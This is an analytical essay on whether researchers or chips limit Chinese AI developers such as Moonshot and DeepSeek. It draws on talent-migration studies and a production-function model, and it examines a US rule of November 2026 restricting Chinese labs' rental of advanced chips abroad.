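Efficiency also makes each additional chip more valuable, because with $A$ 2.5 times as high, one more chip adds 2.5 times as much effective compute. Lower costs also attract more users, and serving them takes more chips. After K3's launch, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of compute, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Three months later it priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3. Moonshot reportedly still expects much longer gaps between its major releases if it loses the chips it uses abroad.

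## Researchers: where they train, where they work and what they need

Moonshot is ahead of Amazon even though Amazon faces no export controls, which suggests that talent might matter more than chips. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was the lead author of several widely cited papers. He returned to China in 2023 to start the company.

A developer's progress may depend mostly on a few people. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, count 194 contributors to DeepSeek's paper on R1, of whom DeepSeek marked only 18 as core. Even if a government blocks chip exports, researchers can take home methods they learned at American labs. Zegart and Johnston therefore see talent as a problem for the United States that export controls can't solve on their own.

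This argument explains why good researchers matter, but it doesn't show that China is short of them. Labs also need electricity, and Chinese labs have plenty of it. Talent would be the binding constraint only if China trained too few top researchers, lost too many of them abroad, or if those who stayed lacked some important skill or attitude.

### The people behind DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston wrote their study for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. They used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers that records each author's institution, to look up the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Their June 2026 update (Hoover Institution, 2026) adds the papers on V3.2 and V4.

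| | First five papers | All seven papers |
|---|---|---|
| People credited | 223 | 356 |
| People with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Whole career at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any affiliation in the United States | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

The number of people grew by 60 percent, while the share who had never worked or studied outside China hardly changed, so DeepSeek can evidently find most of its staff in China. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, 47 were not researchers and worked only on labelling data or in business and compliance.

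OpenAlex also confuses people with similar names. In *Significant errors in author information*, a May 2026 discussion among OpenAlex users, one user listed different people who shared a single entry. The DeepSeek data contain signs of the same problem. Liang Wenfeng moves back and forth between China and the United States in the data, although he took both his degrees at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang count as researchers who went to the United States and stayed, yet both co-wrote all five of the early DeepSeek papers. The American institutions in the data include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and FuelCell Energy.

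Such mistakes list foreign employers for people who never left China, so the true share of home-grown staff may be higher than 54 percent. It could also be lower, because OpenAlex misses degrees and internships abroad that produced no paper.

Zegart and Johnston reject the common view that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced staff. They compare its core team, the 31 people credited on every paper, with the 265 people credited on OpenAI's report on o1, its first reasoning model. In early 2025, the median member of DeepSeek's core team had 501 citations, and the median OpenAI author had 338. But this comparison favors DeepSeek, because it sets only its core team against everyone on OpenAI's list. Across everyone credited on DeepSeek's papers, the median is 249, so the typical researcher at the two labs seems to have had a similar academic record. OpenAI's average is four times as high as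 DeepSeek's because it has more highly cited researchers.

The later rise in DeepSeek researchers' citation counts is poor evidence of better staff. Other researchers cited the company's 2025 papers heavily, which raised the counts of everyone who had worked on them.

### How many Chinese researchers stay in the United States

The Hoover Institution also found that 70 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and concluded that American institutions are training researchers who then leave. A study of DeepSeek's staff can't establish that conclusion. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in the United States and 870 stayed, DeepSeek could hire only from the other 130, so a study of its staff would find that nearly everyone with American training had returned to China.

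Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, avoid this problem by starting with people who were in the United States. They used 2019 data on NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. The original researchers had drawn 175 papers at random from the 1,428 accepted and traced the careers of all 675 authors. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were studying or working at American institutions.

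By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions. Ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be between 79 and 92 percent. About 2.3 percent left each year, and at that rate it would take 30 years for half of them to leave.

The study classifies employers by headquarters location, so someone at an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. It also covers people who were already established in 2019, and new graduates may behave differently. A doctoral student at the University of Texas estimated that 30 percent of the AI researchers around him return to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. This is one person's impression, but it is three times the share in the study's older group.

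Head counts can also understate what returning researchers contribute, because a country can gain a great deal from one person who starts a lab like Moonshot. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, is one of the ten researchers out of 100 who went to China. Another of the ten also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

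### Half of the authors now come from China

China's supply of researchers has grown mainly through people who never leave. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, measured this in its Global AI Talent Tracker, the source of the 2019 data. It counted only NeurIPS authors because it considered them the most likely to make breakthroughs. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* repeated the count for the 2022 conference. For 2025, City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a similar count by The Economist.

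| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began their careers in China | 29% | nearly half | half |
| Began their careers in the United States | 20% | – | 12% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | – |
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% | – |

Most of the rise in the first row had happened by 2022, before ChatGPT's release and before the first export controls could have had much effect.

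The table also gives a rough idea of how many Chinese researchers work in China. If nearly everyone at Chinese institutions comes from China, then 11 out of 29, or 38 percent, worked there in 2019. This is close to the 37 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang report. The same calculation for 2022 gives close to 60 percent. Liang told investors that a little over half of the best Chinese researchers go abroad. That was true of this group in 2019 but seems out of date now, unless he meant a much smaller elite.

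In 2026 counts from ICLR, another leading conference, Chinese institutions accounted for about 40 percent of author affiliations on poster papers and American institutions for about 30 percent, according to AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026). The shares were reversed for oral papers, an honour given to only 4 percent of papers. Relative to their shares of poster papers, American institutions therefore had about 1.8 times as many oral papers as Chinese ones.

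The number of researchers alone can't be what holds Chinese AI developers back. The Star's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* (2026) reports that Tsinghua University had 332 accepted papers at a single conference, and DeepSeek has credited only 356 people across all its main papers. A leading lab needs a few hundred good researchers, and China produces far more than that every year.

### What conference papers don't measure

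MacroPolo (2019) warned in an early version of its count that one conference gives an incomplete picture of a country's talent. The picture has probably become less complete since then, because the leading American labs publish few of their best methods. These counts may omit an OpenAI engineer who has found a much better way to train models, even though they include a student with one modest paper.

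Conference papers are an especially poor measure of the experience needed for very large training runs. The people running them have to judge whether an idea that worked in a small test will also work at full scale, notice early when a run is going wrong, and decide whether to stop it. A mistake can waste weeks of computing on tens of thousands of chips. Researchers publish little about this skill, and they learn it mostly by doing such runs.

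Chinese teams have gained some of this experience by training models such as V4-Pro, LongCat-2.0 and K3. But if Liang's guess about the largest American model is right, its training run was several times as large as any a Chinese lab is known to have attempted, and researchers can learn to train models at that scale only at an American lab.

A better measure of talent, which none of these studies provides, would count the people who have held responsible jobs on training runs of a given size and record where they work now.

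### Recruiting researchers back

Companies can get this experience by hiring from American labs, as Tencent did when it hired Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI. KrASIA reported that the payments company Ant Group, the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS in late 2025 to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities, and that ByteDance was also looking for them.

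American policy has made this recruiting easier. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long delays in renewing student visas since 2018 and prosecutions of Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed. Some Chinese engineers said customs officers had searched their electronic devices or those of their friends. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Travel is also harder, because in late 2025 airlines still flew fewer than 30 percent as many daily flights between the two countries as before the pandemic.

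Yet nearly nine in ten researchers in their sample stayed through all this. The greater risk for the United States seems to be that fewer young researchers come in the first place.

Chinese labs also compete with each other for staff. DeepSeek made its investors promise not to poach its people, which suggests it saw poaching as a real danger. Its core team seems fairly stable so far. The Hoover Institution found 31 people credited on all seven papers, the same number as on the first five. If both studies counted in the same way, these are the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven was also on the first five. Credits are weaker evidence than a staff list, because a lab can credit someone who worked on a model and then left.

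### Safe problems and risky bets

China may have enough skilled researchers but too few working on the right problems, as Yao Shunyu argued at the Beijing summit in January 2026. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says people in China prefer safer problems. Pre-training is very hard, but once others had shown it worked, Chinese teams were confident they could figure it out within months. They are much less willing to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether success is possible.

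Yao also criticized Chinese labs' focus on rankings. A lab that wants to climb a leaderboard works on whatever the leaderboard measures, and a new kind of model may score badly at first. He praised DeepSeek for caring less about scores and more about what is right and what works well in practice.

He thought that American labs might differ more from one another than they do from Chinese ones, so his remarks don't amount to a claim that Chinese culture is the obstacle. He also pointed out that OpenAI started this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023, which could explain part of the difference.

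Lin Junyang of Alibaba blamed investors more than researchers. He said wealthy Americans put money into early electric cars that leaked and even killed people, which wealthy Chinese would not have done. He thought younger people in China were becoming more willing to take risks. Tang Jie of Zhipu agreed, and wanted researchers such as Lin to have more time for new ideas and less customer work.

This kind of caution may itself come from a shortage of chips. Suppose a risky project has a 2 percent chance of a breakthrough. A lab that has enough compute for 100 such projects has an 87 percent chance of at least one breakthrough. A lab with a twentieth of the compute can run five, and its chance is just under 10 percent. Its managers would be sensible to copy what has worked elsewhere, even if they and their staff were as bold as anyone at OpenAI.

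Lin's account fits this explanation. He said OpenAI and others put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, and that his own team could not spare that much. But the explanation works less well for ideas that take little compute to test, and Liang thinks continual learning is one of them. If he is right, a lack of chips is a poor excuse for avoiding that problem, and Yao's complaint is stronger.

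Scarcity can also encourage some kinds of invention. Lin said that a lab with few chips has to design its algorithms and computing systems together, while a rich lab has little reason to. For example, DeepSeek says its V2 model, released in May 2024, needs 93 percent less memory for stored data about earlier tokens than the lab's previous model and cost 42.5 percent less to train. This took original research, though it made an existing kind of model cheaper rather than producing a new kind.

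### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

If researchers can replace chips, China's large supply of them is a way around export controls. How well they can do so is the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, in Whitfill and Wu's constant-elasticity production function, which can also be written as

$$R=\left(aL^{r}+(1-a)K^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $R$ is the lab's research effort, $L$ its skilled staff, $K$ its research compute and $a$ the weight of staff. In words, the formula raises each input to the power $r$, takes a weighted average and then reverses the power. The elasticity follows from $r$:

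$$\sigma=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

When $r$ is 1, a lab can replace one input entirely with the other. When $r$ is extremely negative, research effort depends only on whichever input is scarcer, just as a taxi company gains nothing from extra drivers without extra cars.

Take an American lab with one unit of staff and one of compute, so that $R=1$. A Chinese lab has equally good staff, and as many of them, but only a twentieth of the compute, which is the ratio Liang gave for DeepSeek. Let staff and compute have equal weight, so $a=0.5$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $r$ is −1 and the Chinese lab's research effort is

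$$R=\left(0.5\times1+0.5\times20\right)^{-1}\approx0.095$$

The table gives the results for other values of $\sigma$.

| $\sigma$ | Chinese lab's research effort | Gain from doubling staff | Gain from doubling compute | Staff needed to match the American lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 41% of the American lab's | 85% | 12% | 2.7 times as many |
| 1 | 22% | 41% | 41% | 20 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10% | 2% | 91% | impossible |
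| 0 | 5% | none | 100% | impossible |

In the top row, the Chinese lab has a moderate handicap that it can remove by hiring. Talent could reasonably be said to limit this lab, despite its having so few chips, because extra staff would help seven times as much as the same percentage increase in compute. In the bottom two rows, no amount of hiring can remove the handicap. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, even infinitely many researchers would raise the lab's effort to only 10 percent of the American lab's.

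The results also depend on the weights. If staff have a weight of one quarter and compute three quarters, the Chinese lab reaches only 20 percent in the top row and needs almost eight times as many staff to catch up. The function describes labs that make their own discoveries, but a follower such as DeepSeek can copy some of what it would otherwise have to discover, so its lag in months is weak evidence about $\sigma$.

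Researchers make up for having fewer chips mainly by learning from small experiments. Lin said that his team tested ideas on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it couldn't run every experiment on one with 7 billion. If each test uses the same number of tokens, the smaller model allows nearly four times as many tests with the same compute. If researchers can predict how a method will behave at full size from tests a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would need. But small tests can mislead the lab, because some methods work in small models and fail in large ones.

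AI agents that do research make chips even more valuable, because they turn compute into labour. Suppose an American lab and a Chinese lab each employ 200 people, and the American lab has enough chips for agents that do the work of another 200. The Chinese lab has equally efficient agents but a twentieth of the chips, so its agents do the work of only ten. The American lab then has the labour of 400 people, and the Chinese lab has the labour of 210. The effect is smaller if agents can do only some parts of research, because human labour then remains a bottleneck, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out.

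### Why Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of $\sigma$, 2.58 and −0.10, are close to the top and bottom rows of the table. Both versions of their model use the same data on what labs bought as prices changed. If a lab keeps its costs as low as possible, its compute per employee follows

$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

where $w$ is the average wage and $p$ the price of a unit of compute. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper compared with wages, and labs used far more of it per employee. Each rise of 1 percent in the relative price of labour went with a rise of about 2.6 percent in compute per employee, as if labs were replacing people with chips.

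The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models. It therefore adds the compute used for training, $T$:

$$\ln\frac{K}{L}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+(1-\sigma)\ln T+\text{constant}$$

If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes 1,000 times bigger, an experiment the size of that run costs 100 times as much. By this measure, research compute became more expensive, yet labs spent a growing share of their money on it. They would hardly have done so if extra staff could have done the same job, so the same purchases now imply that experiments complement staff rather than replace them.

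The second version seems more realistic, but its data are weaker. The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a lab can run depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. Because the assumption makes this ratio the same everywhere, the data can't show what labs do when they can run more or fewer of these experiments.

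The ratio could also be far from a third. It is above nine in Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in the same year, though they count only the final runs of released models as training.

The higher estimate isn't very secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, $\sigma$ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, the line between substitutes and complements. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Neither result is clearly different from 1. The method also doesn't suit a lab under export controls, because it assumes that labs can buy as much compute as they want at the going price. The data include one Chinese lab, DeepSeek, and only for 2023 and 2024.

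Later papers haven't settled this question. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), it is still unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to researchers, but leaves this possibility out of its model.

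Company accounts also provide some evidence about $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a lab that pays more for chips and less for staff than its rivals should spend a larger share of its budget on chips, because it can't easily replace them with people. If $\sigma$ is above 1, it should spend a smaller share. Chinese labs probably pay lower salaries than American ones and often pay more for compute. In the accounts that Epoch AI collected, MiniMax spent $3.00 on research compute for every dollar on staff and Zhipu $2.50, while Anthropic spent $1.40. This fits a $\sigma$ below 1. However, Anthropic's figure for staff includes other costs. If those make up half of it, Anthropic spent $2.80 on research compute for every dollar on staff, which is between Zhipu's and MiniMax's figures.

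On balance, the evidence suggests that researchers can't fully make up for a lack of chips, at least in work on the largest models. How much they can make up for is still largely a guess.

### Does a shortage of chips cause a shortage of talent?

All these calculations treat talent and compute as separate inputs. But if Liang is right that researchers learn less when they have few chips, some of China's apparent talent shortage is a delayed effect of its chip shortage.

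Tang Jie gave an example of this at the January summit. In earlier years, he had asked fellow professors at Tsinghua whether they could work on large models. By his rough comparison, companies had 10,000 GPUs and universities had one or none. Many universities have since acquired chips, and many professors who already had the ability but lacked the chips have begun such research.

Chips also affect where researchers choose to live. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago, a researcher who wanted to do the best AI work had to go to the United States, while China now offers many opportunities at the forefront. According to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), Chinese researchers in America continue to drive important work in industry and universities. That people who started out in the same Chinese universities succeed with American resources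 supports Liang's view, but those who leave may have been better or more ambitious to begin with.

Talented researchers can also help a lab get more chips. DeepSeek's researchers made the models that persuaded investors to offer it 50 billion yuan, much of which Liang wants to spend on hardware. A lab with a weaker team would have had less money and, soon, fewer chips. If good teams attract more compute, a simple comparison between labs attributes to chips some of the results that are due to researchers.

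Following researchers who change jobs would help to separate the effects of chips and talent. If the same researchers achieve less after moving from an American lab to a Chinese one with fewer chips, compute probably explains more of the gap. The comparison would need many more people than the ten returnees in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, because someone like Yao takes on a different job when he moves, and his results may take years to appear.

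Research that needs little compute would provide another test. If Chinese researchers do as well as Americans on this research and fall behind only on problems that need a lot of compute, their ability is unlikely to be the main limit. Someone could check this by splitting the ICLR papers into studies that used many chips and studies that used few, then comparing the shares of oral papers in each group. If, among the studies that used few chips, American institutions still got almost twice as many oral papers as Chinese ones relative to their numbers, a lack of chips would be a less convincing explanation. Continual learning could become a similar test if Liang is right about how few chips it takes.

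The most direct evidence would come from a lab whose compute changes suddenly while its staff stays the same. If it loses many of its chips and its next model arrives much later than planned, it was short of chips. If it barely slows down, either its researchers had found ways to do without those chips or something else was limiting it.

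## Rented chips abroad and the US rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. Some labs could lose much of their compute within months, which would make the rule the best test yet of whether chips or talent limit them.

A lab can rent compute without owning or importing a chip. It sends its programs and data over the internet to a data centre in, say, the Malaysian state of Johor, and pays for the hours it uses. This was legal until November 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that selling computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules.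 A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on an Nvidia server in Johor even if it was illegal to ship that server to Beijing.

### Where Chinese companies get their compute

Chinese companies have four sources of compute: chips from Chinese designers, legal imports, smuggled chips and rented compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much each had provided by roughly the end of 2025. These are installed totals, built up over several years:

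| Source | H100e, central estimate | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Rented compute | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. It includes almost 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents, though this considerably understates their usefulness for serving customers.

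The smuggling estimate is much weaker. It adds the 140,000 H100e that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated for 2024 to the 312,000 that ChinaTalk estimated for 2025. ChinaTalk ran a simulation 200,000 times, each time picking random values for the uncertain inputs. Its estimate was 240,000 until news of a single case, an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised it by 30 percent.

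Rented compute is the largest source and the hardest to count, since cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower bounds. Chip designers sold about 20 million H100e between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting chips that buyers don't rent out and those that American labs use leaves an upper bound of about 9 million. Reported deals with Chinese companies give a lower bound of 670,000, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to that.

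Rented compute would make up 36 percent of the Chinese total using ChinaTalk's figure of one million, or 27 percent using 670,000. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the share at roughly 30 percent. About a third seems a fair estimate, though all three figures probably rely on some of the same press reports.

ChinaTalk also estimated the total from demand. In a companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino calculated that Chinese companies would need at least 558,000 H100e to train and serve their models. Corvino then assumed that the whole stock of chips runs at 20 percent utilization, which gives 2.8 million, the same as the count of chips. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on the assumed utilization. At 40 percent, the estimate would be 1.4 million, and at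 10 percent it would be 5.6 million.

The delay in sending data between China and a data centre abroad seems unlikely to stop Chinese labs from using rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. During training, nearly all the traffic is between chips in the same building, and the lab mainly has to upload its data once and download the finished model. A reader who made this point thought China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

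### How much each year adds

One forecast was that China would acquire chips equivalent to 320,000 B300s in 2026, or about 800,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 375,000 to 1.5 million H100e. About 60 percent of that was expected to come from legal imports of Nvidia's H200, 25 percent from Huawei's Ascends, and the rest from smuggled chips and from Ascends that foreign foundries made illegally. The forecast didn't include rented compute.

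The forecast was too high for imports and probably too low for domestic chips. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China. Epoch AI expects Huawei alone to make 880,000 H100e this year, more than four times the forecast's figure for Ascends. Chinese designers' total output in 2026 may be 1.4 to 1.9 million H100e.

Before the rule, rented compute was expected to grow even faster. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the compute Chinese companies could use abroad would rise from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is about as much as China's whole chip industry makes in 2026. The rule could therefore hurt Chinese labs more by preventing this growth than by cutting off chips they already use.

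Replacing even the first million would be difficult. Smugglers would need more than three years at the 2025 rate. Replacing them with Huawei's chips would take about 2 million Ascend 950s, more than all the AI chips Huawei is making this year.

### Money or access?

Chinese companies also have less to spend. According to China Money Network, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could more than double their combined capital spending to about $104 billion in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion, over six times as much. The gap may not close soon. Analysts now expect spending by American technology giants to pass $1 trillion in 2027, according to a CNBC report cited in Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*.

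If money were the only difference, China would own about a sixth as much compute as the United States. King puts the actual share in 2026 at less than 5 percent. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China implies a higher share, about 11 percent of the 16 million that King attributes to the main American cloud companies. In either case, money could account for most of the gap, and the rest would come from weaker chips, higher prices and export controls.

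This probably overstates the role of money, because a company that can't buy chips has less reason to budget for them. Alibaba has warned that it may build fewer data centres in response to the new rule. Capital spending also excludes rent. China Money Network reports that Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 graphics processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If these are B300s, they would cost about $6.3 billion a year at the hourly rental price in late November, though a long lease is normally cheaper.

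That price was $7.19 per chip, according to an index cited by The Business Times, which also carried Reuters' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Eight chips running all year cost

$$7.19\times8\times8{,}760\approx\$504{,}000$$

In early November, an eight-chip server cost $2.8 million on the Chinese black market, enough to rent the same chips abroad for five and a half years. Renting therefore gave Chinese labs access to Nvidia's best chips at close to the world price, and money was the main limit for a lab that could find a data centre with room. The rule removes this option, so labs should become more clearly limited by a shortage of chips.

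### What the rule requires

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still doesn't treat cloud computing as an export, so it controls the supply of chips to data centres instead. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence before it exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips that it knows will go to a data centre supplying "significant" compute to Chinese companies. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the customer's own office is. The same restriction covers Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case.

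A data centre that first uses the chips for other customers still needs a licence to start supplying Chinese companies on that scale later. Morrison Foerster point out that building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the need for a licence either.

Compute becomes significant above 12 million TPP, added up across all data centres that work together as one system. At its 4-bit speed, a B300 has a TPP of 54,000. The limits are therefore

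$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824}\approx758\text{ H100s}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{54{,}000}\approx222\text{ B300s}$$

Three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks stay just below the second limit. They are enough to run many experiments and serve a modest number of customers, but not to train a leading model. Cunningham estimated 12 weeks of pre-training on 3,000 GB300s for Kimi K3, so the same work on 222 would take about three years.

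Data centres that already rented significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The threat is vague but serious for a business that needs new Nvidia chips every year or two.

BIS was more lenient in May, when it confirmed that foreign units of Chinese companies need licences to buy advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reported that such units in countries like Malaysia might already have obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using their existing chips until further notice, but did not define "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

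The November rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. Oracle can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but it needs one if it knows that Tencent will use more than a few hundred of the best chips there.

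### The gaps

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. This matters a great deal for ByteDance, whose app TikTok depends on them. The same chips can switch from recommending videos to training a language model within a day, and an outsider would struggle to tell which task they were running.

Chinese customers may also be hard to identify. The rule requires data centres and exporters to check who owns their customers, but several companies often stand between the chips and the user. The Business Times, citing the New York Times, reports that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by YTL. An exporter who knew only the first buyer could easily miss that Alibaba was the user.

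A Chinese lab could try to rent 200 B300s from each of 20 unconnected operators. It couldn't combine the chips for one large training run, but it could divide its customers or smaller experiments among the operators. It is also unclear whether the rule covers chips that never leave the United States, since it applies to exports and transfers and BIS says it targets overseas data centres.

The largest uncertainty is how BIS will use its discretion. It could approve many licences or almost none, and it may revise the rule after the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

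### The first weeks

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to compute. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres.

Lenders and suppliers also reacted. Kok and colleagues report that bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told them that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. These decisions are better evidence than the warnings from Tencent and Alibaba, because the banks and suppliers are giving up business. They don't show a permanent loss, though, since the loan and the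 deliveries could resume once lawyers work out what the rule allows.

The cost of renting a B300 outside China fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, while the black-market price of a B300 server in China rose by as much as 21 percent during November. Asian data centres also began to look for American clients to replace Chinese ones. This is what one would expect if the rule had shut out Chinese buyers who were willing to pay, but part of each price change came before the rule.

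In the most specific forecast, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Such a leak could benefit Moonshot if it encouraged Washington to relax the rule or Beijing to help with domestic chips. But the admission was also risky for a start-up, because customers and investors may prefer a competitor that expects no delay.

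### Who has most to lose

Ho considers start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable. They own few data centres and might have to rent from their Chinese rivals, who also need the chips. He thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are in the best position because they invested early in data centres and hardware at home.

In absolute terms, ByteDance may lose more than any start-up. Its cluster with Oracle in Johor was the biggest unknown in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute. But ByteDance can afford domestic chips and can use the exemption for recommender systems, while Moonshot sells little besides its language models.

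DeepSeek seems less exposed because it plans to rely on a very large cluster of Huawei chips, but it may still suffer indirectly. Ho says buyers like DeepSeek already wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips, and companies that lose their rented compute will now compete for the same supply.

Moonshot was already short of compute in July, as Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Any further shortage has to be measured against the July shortage, about which outsiders know little.

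### The rule as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes one factor for some people or companies and leaves others alone, much as a researcher would in a laboratory. Here the factor is compute. Suppose a lab normally takes $T$ months between major models and loses a share $r$ of its compute. If compute sets the pace for a share $c$ of that time, the new interval is

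$$T'=T\left((1-c)+\frac{c}{1-r}\right)$$

For a lab that normally takes six months, this gives:

| Share of compute lost | Compute never sets the pace ($c=0$) | Half the time ($c=0.5$) | All the time ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 months | 7.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 70% | 6 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Moonshot's forecast of a delay of a year or more would make sense if it rents at least half of its compute and chips always limit its progress, or if it rents at least two thirds and chips limit its progress half the time. A lab that rents about 30 percent of its compute, the Chinese average, would be delayed by less than three months even if chips were its only constraint. A delay that short would be hard to tell from an ordinary postponement, so the clearest evidence will come from the labs that rent the largest share of their compute.

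The formula treats the models as equally ambitious. A lab with fewer chips can keep to its schedule by training a smaller model or improving an old one. Zhipu did something like this on 23 November. It released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while its planned GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, was late. Release dates are therefore useful only when considered with the size of new models and how far they lag behind American ones.

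GLM-5.5 also shows how hard it will be to isolate the effect of chips. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, but the release was delayed. One of Reuters' sources said the delay was partly due to American labs' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and that the new rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either the safeguards or the rule could be responsible.

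The timing and kind of delay may help show whether lost compute or blocked distillation caused it. Distillation mainly speeds up post-training, while a loss of compute also affects experiments and pre-training. If Moonshot's next base model is late or smaller than planned, chips are the more likely cause. If the base model is large and on time but the finished product disappoints at coding and agent tasks, blocked distillation is a better explanation.

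Comparing labs would also help. If $\Delta$ is the change in a lab's release interval after the rule, the effect of losing rented compute is roughly

$$\Delta_{\text{heavy renters}}-\Delta_{\text{other Chinese labs}}$$

Subtracting the second term removes whatever slows all Chinese labs equally. But if Moonshot and MiniMax begin renting from Alibaba or Tencent, those companies will have fewer chips for their own models and may slow down too, in which case the comparison would understate the damage. The comparison would also rest on very few labs, each releasing perhaps two major models a year.

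The chip hypothesis would look doubtful if the heavy renters lost most of their overseas compute and still released major models every six months through 2027, without making them smaller or falling further behind. Someone would need to check that the labs had really lost the compute and not replaced it, since generous licences, hidden customers, smuggled chips or a quick switch to Huawei could each keep a lab on schedule. If instead its engineers got the same results from half the chips, that would be good evidence that talent can make up for a shortage.

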